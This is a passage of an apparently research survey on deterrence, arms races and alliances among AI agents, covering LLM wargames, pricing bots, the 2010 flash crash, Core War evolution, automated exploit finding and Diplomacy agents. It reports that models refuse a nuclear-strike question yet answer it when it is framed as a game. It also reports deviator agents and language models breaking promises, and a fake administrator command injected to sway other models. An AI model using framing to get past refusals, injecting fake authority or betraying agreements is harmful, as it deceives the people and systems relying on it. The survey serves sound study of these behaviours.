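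Models can recite history from their training data, which is a problem for any claim about deterrence. If a model playing the Soviet Union in 1962 withdraws its missiles from Cuba, it may be responding to the American threat or repeating what happened. Fictional countries reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a model can recognise the type of crisis even if the names are new. Payne's two powers had recognisable counterparts, and their leaders resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev.

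Changing only the names of the countries in a scenario can change whether a model attacks. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test on his blog, Fitoussi (2026) put Claude on both sides of a confrontation between the United States and China. As the United States, it attacked China in 10 of 12 runs, but as China it never attacked the United States. In another scenario, a strike on an enemy missile battery would save 1,000 civilians and kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. The numbers are small and the test covers only a few situations, but the 10-to-0 gap is hard to explain by anything except what the model associates with the names.

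Calling a decision a game can change how a model responds. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if it believed the weapons were real.

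This sensitivity also appears in simpler games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated game by the same factor, which makes no difference in theory, and found that five models changed how often they cooperated. This is a problem for the token games described earlier, which assume that players ignore such changes. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story made models play more selfishly.

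*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, concluded that strategy mattered more than wording. Models decided how much to contribute to a common pot, first under technical rules and then in a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94 percent of its tokens in both versions. The results for OpenAI's o1-mini support this conclusion less clearly, since the share of free riders fell from 69 percent under the technical rules to 46 percent in the story.

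### Treating one another, or writing about states

So far, the crisis simulations show more about how language models portray states than about how AI systems treat one another. Payne's models had nothing of their own at stake. The territory was imaginary, the personalities were assigned, and each model was told it faced a head of government, not another AI system. The models kept track of their opponents' behaviour, but Payne never changed an opponent's behaviour while holding everything else fixed, so we can't tell how much this affected their decisions.

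Chupilkin's game comes closer, since it has no countries and the agents' instructions describe only the rules. But the moves are named "attack" and "do nothing", and in other experiments models played the prisoner's dilemma differently when the moves had neutral names. The agents also cannot retaliate. His results are decent evidence that some models strike first when they can't rule out being struck, at least under that wording.

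Models may also escalate over time without reacting to each other. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts between countries played by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. A score for the models' tolerance of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The two sides may have provoked each other, but models may also tend to make a war story worse as it goes on, whatever the opponent does. Running the same number of turns against a passive opponent would help distinguish these explanations.

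Benchmarks that put policy questions to a single model can't show whether theories of deterrence and arms races apply to interacting AI systems. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes one such benchmark for nuclear policy, which may be useful to governments that want AI advice but involves no opponent.

An experiment that separated the two explanations would keep the rules and payoffs fixed and change the story. The players would lead nuclear states in one version, be software agents competing for computing time in another, and have no roles in a third, where they would choose between moves called X and Y. In every version, the players would be told the payoffs as numbers and whether they add up over the rounds. An attack wouldn't end the game, so the victim could strike back.

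The experimenter would then replace the opponent with a simple program that retaliates after every attack in half of the games and never retaliates in the other half. The model would first see a few practice rounds to learn which kind it faced. If it attacked the retaliating program less often in all three stories, the threat of retaliation would be deterring it. If its attacks depended on the story but not on the program, it would be reproducing patterns from its training data. If retaliation reduced attacks only in the story about states, the model would have learned a rule about how states behave, which might not apply to its dealings with other software. About 190 games per version, split evenly between the retaliating and non-retaliating programs, would usually be enough to detect a fall in attacks from 70 to 50 percent.

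The computing-time version could use real stakes. Each agent would have a task to finish, such as a set of programming problems, and a successful attack would take away computing time that the other agent needed to finish its task. If the prospect of losing its own computing time kept an agent from attacking, this would be deterrence between AI systems in the strict sense. The experimenter could also tell some agents that their opponent was a person and others that it was an AI system, when the opponent was actually the same program in both cases. Comparing the two groups would show whether models treat AI opponents differently from human ones, which none of the simulations above was designed to test.

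## Arms races between automated systems: feedback and coevolution

In an arms race, each side has to drive the other. A language model that makes a war story more violent as it goes on, whatever its opponent does, is therefore not in an arms race. Two programs can drive each other through feedback, in which each follows fixed rules that make it escalate when the other does. They can also do so through coevolution, in which each side keeps changing its rules to beat the other's latest version.

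### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began working on the mathematics of feedback while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two nations. Each nation arms faster the more weapons its rival has, and slower the more it has itself, because weapons are expensive and tiring to keep up:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

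rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation responds to the other, and the restraint terms *α* and *β* measure how much the burden of its own weapons restrains it. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make a nation arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Each is negative if the nation is content.

The two levels settle down if *αβ* > *kl*, meaning the product of the restraint terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms. If *y* rises by one unit, *x* eventually rises by *k*/*α*, which then raises *y* by *l*/*β* times as much. Each round of responses is therefore *kl*/*αβ* times the size of the last, so the disturbance dies out if this ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

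Suppose two nations each have a reaction term of 1 and a grievance term of 3. If their restraint terms are 2, both settle at an armament level of 3, but if their restraint terms are 0.5, they arm without limit. Negative grievances, which represent contentment, don't necessarily prevent this. With grievances of −1 and restraint terms still at 0.5, the nations balance at 2 each, but the balance is unstable, so they race if they start slightly above 2 and disarm if they start slightly below it. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's conclusion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

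Adding parties can also start a race. With reactions of 1 and restraints of 1.5, any two nations are stable. But if three such nations all react to one another, each nation's combined reaction to its two rivals is 2, which exceeds its restraint of 1.5.

The evidence that states follow Richardson's equations is thin. Richardson found that the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose almost linearly with the total, as the equations predict for an unstable pair, but there are only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that domestic arms industries could produce the same growth without either side reacting to the other. He reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan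 seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then broke down, around the time both became nuclear powers.

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This is a doubtful description of a government but an accurate one of a program with a fixed reaction rule.

### Two booksellers' programs

In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Two sellers had new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them, as he describes in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset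 its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27 percent a day.

Eisen never saw the programs, but the rules he inferred fit very well. They predict from the first day's price that bordeebook would ask about $3,536,674 by the end of the next day, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give almost exactly the peak price of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. At this rate, a $100 book would reach that price in about 52 days.

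This is Richardson's model with the grievance terms set to zero. Each program moves its price towards a fixed multiple of the other's, so both restraint terms are 1 and the reaction terms are 0.9983 and 1.270589. The product of the reaction terms exceeds the product of the restraint terms, so the prices grow without limit. Profnath's rule alone would have lowered prices, but any markup above 0.17 percent by bordeebook was enough to outweigh it.

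Neither seller wanted a race. Eisen assumes that profnath simply wanted to have the cheapest copy. He suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and meant to buy profnath's if anybody placed an order, which would explain the markup. Unlike the simulated sellers discussed earlier, the programs didn't learn to keep prices high. The race stopped because somebody noticed it, not because of anything in the pricing equations. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

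### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated it, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their findings at length.

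At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. As trading volume rose, the selling program placed more orders (CNNMoney, 2010). The high-frequency traders then began to pass the same contracts among themselves. According to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. A program that measured only volume could not distinguish this from a busy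 market that could absorb more sales.

The loop resembles the booksellers', but none of these accounts measures one of its factors, which is how much trading the program's own sales set off. Suppose each contract it sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then sells another 0.09*m* contracts, so its sales grow from one round to the next only if *m* is above about 11. If ordinary buyers bought the contracts and kept them, *m* would be close to 1 and the loop would die out. Fast traders passing contracts back and forth could raise *m* a great deal.

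The cause was later disputed. In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. Fortune (2016) reports that he placed about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and the CFTC found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

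Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and confirmed the imbalance, but only at prices far from where anyone was trading. On a range of sample days, imbalances that far from the trading price had almost no effect on later prices. They grant that some trading program may have been watching those orders, which nobody can now disprove. They mostly agree with the regulators' first account. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence for another cause. Traders who normally keep prices aligned across markets may have stopped doing so, which would have left the big seller with only the buyers in its own market.

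Kirilenko and colleagues come closest to testing whether the programs followed fixed rules, as Richardson's equations assume. The relation between price changes and trading was the same during the crash as on the three days before for high-frequency traders, but it changed for slower intermediaries.

Heavy automated trading isn't enough to cause a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any other day. Market conditions were similarly tense, and prices moved similarly in the same hour, but without the sudden drop and rebound of 6 May. Researchers can't rerun either day, and they don't have the trading programs' code.

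The fall ended when an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The pause probably broke the loop, though Aldrich and colleagues mention that traders may instead have come back because they could trust the data again. Reports of trades in a major share fund had been arriving later and later, and the recovery began just after the system started to label them as delayed.

### From flash crash to flash war

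Some writers on autonomous weapons fear a military version of the crash. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre calls it a flash war, in which weapons on both sides react to one another faster than people can intervene, and a small incident becomes a battle that nobody ordered. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones operating close together, where one side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Scharre adds that a financial exchange can halt trading, but no comparable authority can pause a war.

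The crash supports part of this argument, since automated systems did interact within seconds in a way that their owners hadn't intended. But escalation also requires the responses to grow, which depends on the reaction factors. For the booksellers, both factors are known to at least four digits. For the flash crash, one rule is known and researchers have had to infer the rest from trading records. For autonomous weapons, the factors are only assumed. If a drone answers each shot with one shot and sometimes fails to detect an attack, the product of the factors is below 1 and a false alarm fades away. If it answers each shot with two, an exchange can grow until one side runs out of ammunition.

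A military could measure its own factor by running its control software in a simulator, feeding in a single false alarm, and counting the shots that follow. It can't easily test the enemy's software the same way, and the result depends on both. The flash war is therefore an extrapolation, though experiments could replace it with a measurement. A military could also build in a pause like the exchange's, but if striking first is a large advantage, a side that pauses alone may lose its weapons.

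### Improving against a growing list of rivals

Smith contrasts Richardson with the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who in 1979 were much more precise about who is racing. A fox chasing a rabbit is in a race between individuals, like a submarine hunting a ship. Over many generations, foxes also become better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping, just as designers build better submarines after earlier ones fail. This slower race is between lineages. Richardson's equations can't describe it well because they keep the reaction rules fixed, but in this race the rules change.

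Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran such a race between programs in *Digital Red Queen*. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and try to crash each other. The game does not distinguish between code and data in memory, so a warrior can attack by writing an invalid instruction where its opponent is about to read. Some warriors overwrite memory at random, some copy themselves, and others search for their opponent before attacking.

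The experiment started with a warrior written by a person. In round one, a language model evolved a second warrior to beat it. In round two, it evolved a third to do well in a battle with the first two, and so on, with the older warriors left unchanged. Within a round, the search repeated four steps:

1. It picked a warrior at random from an archive.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrote the code in a way that might improve it.
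3. The new warrior fought 20 battles from random starting positions and scored points for surviving and for outlasting the others.
4. The archive sorted warriors by how many processes they ran and how much memory they used, and kept only the best of each type.

The last step preserves variety. When the researchers kept only a single best warrior, the search did worse.

The experiment used 96 different starting warriors. The paper mentions 1,920 archives, or 20 rounds per run if each round produced one archive. The experiment also varied how many past champions a new warrior had to face, from only the latest one up to ten.

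To measure progress, they tested the evolved warriors against 317 warriors written by people, none of which the search had used as test opponents. A warrior's generality is the share of these that it beats or draws with. For comparison, they had also run single rounds against each of 294 human warriors. Almost every target lost to at least one evolved warrior, but on average a single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9 percent of them, because it had specialised in defeating its one target. Average generality rose steadily with more rounds, whatever the length of the history. One of the best warriors beat or drew with about 85 percent of the human ones.

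Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour over successive rounds, which Kumar and colleagues measured by comparing each warrior's scores against all the human opponents. Their code did not become more alike, since a numerical summary of the program text varied as much between runs at the end as at the start. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in insects and mammals. The convergence in behaviour is weak, however. It shows only in averages over many runs, and on their fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

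The race itself may not explain the growing generality, because a warrior from round 20 has faced more rivals than one from round one but also descends from far more rounds of search. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which would spend the same total effort against a single unchanging opponent. The long history of rivals also slows change by design, since each new champion is a smaller part of the opposition. Past champions don't adapt, so this is one lineage training against its own past, not two developers responding to each other. The language model proposes changes without learning how its battles went, and the improvement comes from selection.

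### Races that climb and races that circle

A program that always beats its latest rival may not be improving overall. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to whatever beats the other's last move. Every new version wins, but after three rounds both programs are back to their original moves. Results that compare each new version only with the one before it would show only wins.

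Facing more past rivals slows the circling. Suppose each new version must do as well as possible against the last two moves, not just the last one. Against rock and paper, the best choice is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. The next version faces paper twice and chooses scissors. Each move lasts two rounds, so a full circle takes six rounds instead of three. When each version faces the complete history, moves last longer and longer.

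Kumar and colleagues found the same tendency. They counted cycles, meaning sets of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. When new warriors faced as many as ten past champions instead of one, the number of cycles fell by 77 percent.

The distinction matters when the phrase "arms race" is applied to cyberattacks or to detection of AI-written text. A climbing race leaves both sides more capable against outsiders. In a circling race, both sides spend resources on constant change, and an old attack can become effective again as soon as the defender stops preparing for it. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to keep old versions and test the newest one against all of them and against outside opponents. Rising win rates against all these opponents mean the race is climbing, while a loss to a much earlier version suggests it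 is circling.

### Does automation favour attack or defence?

Even when both sides in an arms race keep improving, one may improve faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that which side gains can depend on how much both invest. In several kinds of conflict, growing investment favours attack at first and defence later. A small army can't guard a long border, so an invader gains from having a few more troops and choosing where to cross. Once both armies are large enough to cover the whole border, no gaps remain. They made a similar argument about software, where an attacker needs a flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed.

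Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use 20*q*(1 − *q*) flaws on average. This number rises until *q* reaches 1/2, then falls.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that at least one is usable |
|---|---|---|
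| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

Improving both sides' tools helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. But since one flaw may be enough to break in, the defender isn't safe until the tools find nearly every flaw.

The model overstates the defender's success because it treats every flaw the defender finds as fixed. If the defender repairs only a fraction *f* of what it finds before the attacker strikes, the attacker has 20*q*(1 − *fq*) flaws to use. With *f* at 0.8, four flaws remain even when both sides find everything. With *f* at one half or less, the number of usable flaws never starts to fall as *q* rises, so every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. Under these assumptions, who benefits from automation depends on how fast the defender repairs flaws.

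Recent results give very different values for *f*. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which fully automated systems searched large programs for planted flaws. Together they found 54 and patched 43, so *f* was about 0.8. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. *BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. When given a flaw, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents patched it in about 90 percent of cases but exploited it in only 33 to 58 percent. The best agent at finding flaws without help succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases.

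The gap between patching and exploiting, which had made defence look strong in these tests, soon narrowed. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but had turned flaws into working attacks in only two of several hundred attempts. A month later, Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times in the same test. Anthropic also said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the new model had found in all kinds of software were still unpatched. That figure dates from soon after the discoveries, before maintainers had much time to act, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws stay open in the end. It does show how far *f* can fall when a model finds flaws faster than people can check and install patches, however quickly those patches are written.

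The model leaves out one advantage for the defender, which is that a developer can search its own program for flaws before releasing it. If both sides use the same tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the developer can remove the ones an attacker would probably have found. Anthropic gave defenders this kind of head start when it let selected companies use Mythos Preview before the general public. The head start is less useful for old software that is already in wide use.

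The tools also make the security dilemma harder to escape, because a system that searches code for flaws looks the same whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them. A rival has a reason to attack early if it expects the defender's tools to fix the flaws soon, much as a declining power has a reason to attack a rising one before it grows stronger.

### When defence is good enough to deter

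Deterrence by denial is the case in which defence wins clearly enough that an attacker doesn't try. Let *s* be the attacker's chance of success, *G* its gain from succeeding and *c* the cost of an attempt. Without any threat of retaliation, attacking pays only if

*sG* > *c*.

If stolen data are worth $10,000 and an attempt costs $100, the defender has to push the chance of success below 1 percent to deter an attack. If automation cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, the chance has to fall below one in 10,000. Cheaper attempts can therefore undo deterrence by denial even when the defences are as strong as before. A threat of retaliation can make up some of the difference. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 adds $100 to the expected cost of an attempt, which brings the threshold back to about 1 percent.

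Denial avoids most of the problems that weaken punishment. The defender doesn't have to find out who attacked, or convince anyone that it would later carry out a threat even if doing so hurt it too. Denial also needs no promise to spare those who comply, because it doesn't harm a would-be attacker that stays away.

Deterrence through strong defence should also be easier for a learning agent to discover than deterrence through retaliation. In the pricing experiments, a language model hardly ever tried a price war, so it couldn't learn to use one as a threat. An attacker, by contrast, meets the defence every time it attacks, and it can learn to stop from repeated failures, without any retaliation. This is a prediction from how such agents learn, and an experimenter could test it by training the same attacker against a strong defence in one run and a weak defence with reliable retaliation in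 another.

An attacker that doesn't learn from its failures can be deterred only if it knows in advance that it will probably fail, and what it knows can matter as much as the defence itself. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) analyses a game in which two generals divide their troops between two battlefields. An attacking soldier deserts if he thinks his chance of capture exceeds the reward for attacking divided by the penalty for capture.

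In their example, each general has two soldiers and chooses among the three possible ways to divide them between left and right with equal probability. In one case, the attacker sends one soldier to each side and the defender puts both on the left. Attacking soldiers who know only the generals' strategies put their chance of capture at 5/9. Those who also know the actual division, but not which side they will be on, put it at 1/2. Those who know their side as well know that capture is certain on the left and impossible on the right. If soldiers are deterred when their chance of capture is above 0.52, the same defence deters both attackers at the first level of knowledge, neither at the second, and only the one on the left at the third.

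The paper is about human soldiers, but the threshold rule would also describe a program written to follow it exactly. A defender that is strong overall would then want to reveal its strength but hide where its gaps are, which is difficult if it has to show its code. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could explain 46 percent of the differences in their warriors' generality from the program text alone, so an inspector can learn something about a program's strength without fighting it. An attacker could also use the same text to find where to strike.

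Soldiers and programs differ most in the threshold, the chance of capture needed to deter an attack. A captured soldier loses his freedom, but when a defender detects and deletes an intruding program, its owner may lose only the cost of starting another copy. If the penalty for capture is smaller than the reward for attacking, the threshold rises above 1, and even certain capture doesn't deter. The defender must then stop every attempt or make the attacker lose something more expensive to replace, such as a software flaw that becomes useless once an attack reveals it.

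## Alliances among AI systems: forming, enforcing and breaking them

An AI system that can't deter an attacker alone may be able to do so with allies, but alliances carry risks. Glenn Snyder described two that states face. One is abandonment, when an ally fails to help, and the other is entrapment, when an ally's quarrel draws a state into a fight it has no interest in. Guarding against one risk tends to increase the other, because a firm promise reassures an ally but may also encourage it to pick fights.

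Software could face the same trade-off. Suppose the security agents of two firms agree to block any network that attacks either of them. One agent might do nothing when the other is attacked, or it might have to block its own firm's customers because of a dispute the other agent started.

States also have to choose between joining the weaker side against the stronger, called balancing, and joining the stronger side, called bandwagoning. Suppose three agents have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two can beat the third, and the winners divide the prize in proportion to their strength. The weakest gets 2/5 of the prize with the middle agent but only 2/6 with the strongest. The middle agent gets 3/5 with the weakest but only 3/7 with the strongest. The two weaker agents therefore balance against the strongest. If the strongest agent had a strength of 6, it could beat both of them together, and joining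 it might be their only way to get anything.

### A prize that any two can take

That result depends on the fixed rule for sharing. In a coalition game without such a rule, players can make each other any offer. A grouping is core-stable if no set of players could leave together and all do better. It is Nash-stable if no single player would gain by moving to another group or acting alone.

Suppose any two of three players, A, B and C, can take a prize of 1 and divide it as they like. A and B first agree to take half each. C then offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4, which is better for both of them. A now has nothing, so it offers C an even split, and C accepts. That leaves B with nothing, and it can offer A 0.6. An equal three-way split isn't stable either, because any two players could drop the third and raise their shares from 1/3 to 1/2.

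In fact, a better offer can break every division. To be safe from such offers, each pair must already have at least 1 between them:

A + B ≥ 1, B + C ≥ 1, A + C ≥ 1.

Adding these up counts each player twice, so the three shares must total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. The players can therefore keep changing partners even if they are fully rational and hide nothing from each other.

A binding agreement would end this, for instance if A and B committed through code that both could read. But the game doesn't determine which pair signs first.

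The order of proposals can also decide the outcome. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and two votes are enough to pass a proposal. If Carol gets to propose, she will give Bob enough to win his vote and leave Alice with nothing. Alice would therefore settle for nothing when Bob proposes, and Bob could take the whole prize. Carol can foresee this, so she settles for nothing in the first round, and Alice takes everything. In the paper's experiments with people, divisions became more equal as the game became more complex.

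### Learning agents and contracts

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied whether agents that learn by trial and error form alliances without help. They define an alliance dilemma as a situation where two players would gain by working together against a third, but each is tempted to let its partner down or afraid that its partner will. They generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random, and in 54 percent of them one player could create this dilemma for the other two by sticking to a fixed strategy.

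Their main experiment used a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and each turn must give one to another player or throw it away. Whoever has received the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, shared if there is a tie. If everybody throws their chips away, each player gets 1/3. Two players who swap chips get 1/2 each. But if one gives a chip and gets none back, its partner can win the whole prize.

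Three agents that learned independently ended up discarding all their chips. The researchers then replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever the first agent did. The first agent learned to give chips to this program, and the two shared the prize. The agent could therefore learn to use an alliance with a reliable partner, even though the three learners had failed to form one.

Next, Hughes and colleagues let the agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could offer a contract by naming a partner, an action for itself and an action for the partner. If two agents made matching offers, the software forced both to comply. Two agents with this ability consistently shut out a third that lacked it. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated throughout training, much as the three-player example would suggest.

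A 1-point penalty for breaking a contract could replace the forced compliance, but only if agents were also made to sign some contracts chosen at random. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of their contracts, so with the penalty alone they would learn never to sign any. The small language model that hardly ever tried a price war had a similar difficulty. Agents trained with the penalty first learned to sign contracts to throw chips away, and only later contracts to swap them. They also gave each other fewer chips than agents whose contracts were binding.

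### Betrayal and punishment in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and each tries to capture a majority of the supply centres. One player's unit can support another's, so allies can win battles that neither would win alone. The players negotiate before every turn and then all move at once, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

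*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) started with agents that had learned to play Diplomacy without communicating, and added a procedure for agreeing on contracts about the next turn. A peace contract ruled out attacks between two players, while a more detailed contract specified every move that both would make. When contracts were binding, agents with detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Peace contracts gave an advantage of up to 56 percent.

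The researchers then made the contracts breakable and introduced a deviator, an agent that signed contracts and then chose its best move assuming its partner would comply. The deviator won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Some agents refused all further contracts with a player that had broken one, which reduced the contract-breaker's advantage. Others punished the contract-breaker for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the contract-breaker's. When punishing agents were in the majority, they won considerably more often than the contract-breakers.

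Kramár and colleagues built a smarter deviator that broke its first contract only when the immediate gain was large enough and the other players were weak enough. They tuned both thresholds for the best results against six punishing agents.

| Tuned deviator against six punishing agents | Peace contracts | Detailed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
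| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a punishing agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment therefore deterred nearly all betrayal, except near the end of the game, when little time remained for it. The win rates of about 53 percent overstate the benefit of betrayal, because the deviator betrayed only once it was in a strong position. However, a deviator with more than two thresholds to adjust might have done better, so the small advantage isn't an upper limit.

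This is good evidence of deterrence between programs, because the researchers varied whether the other agents punished. The same kind of deviator prospered when they didn't and lost its advantage when most of them did. However, the experiment doesn't explain why an agent would choose to punish, since the researchers built that behavior in. Punishing also hurts the agent that does it, especially when many players break their contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that the punishing population was only close to an equilibrium, and that if agents kept learning, they might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves.

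The experiment is also much more about abandonment and betrayal than entrapment. Each contract covered a single turn, so an agent that disliked its partner's war could decline the next contract.

### Language models as allies

Language models can play Diplomacy in ordinary language without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had several models play France and used GPT-4o to identify the promises each model made and check whether its next orders kept them. The table shows the share of its promises that each model broke over eight games.

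| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support another player's unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Allies that relied on these models for support would usually not have received it. But some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while support requires a correctly written order. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid, and Duffy and colleagues mention that support orders were often among them. Comparing each broken promise with the orders the model tried to give would help show whether the model broke it deliberately.

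Kimi K2 broke 51 percent of its promises and Gemini 35 percent, partly because they made different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi's were promises to join attacks, which every model usually broke. With Kimi's mix of promises, Gemini would have broken about 40 percent.

For all models except Claude Opus 4, relations with the other players worsened steeply as the model gained territory. Duffy and colleagues describe this as the growing power coming to see everyone else as an enemy. The pattern resembles balancing, but balancing would require the weaker players to unite against the growing power.

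OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army, and this may have held it back. It scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 in games without negotiation, but only 0.65 points more in games with negotiation, a difference that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends.

Some language models will also change sides for reasons that have nothing to do with their interests. In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral Small. Inserting a fake administrator's command into its messages shifted the others' allegiance more than twice as far as the most successful form of persuasion.

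Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested a game closer to the three-player example. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, one of whom proposed a plan for all three to vote on. If the vote failed, each party received a fallback payoff. In the games where interests conflicted, at least one available plan would have benefited everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all 15 left one party worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three parties.

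Unanimity thus prevented two parties from ganging up on the third, but it usually led to deadlock. In one game of a later experiment with Qwen3-Next-80B, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 to the three parties. The second party asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second party vetoed. Over 60 games, the party with something to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered such a plan only six times. When the proposer could also see how many parties would gain from each plan, it offered one 31 times, and all 31 proposals passed. Most of these deals therefore failed because of a poor proposal, not because the parties couldn't trust each other to keep an agreement.

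Enforcement still matters when each model would gain by cheating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models. The most effective were contracts that attached payments to the models' actions and mediators that could act on the models' behalf. Cooperation based on repeated play fell drastically when partners changed. This is a particular problem for alliances, since each member may leave for a better offer.

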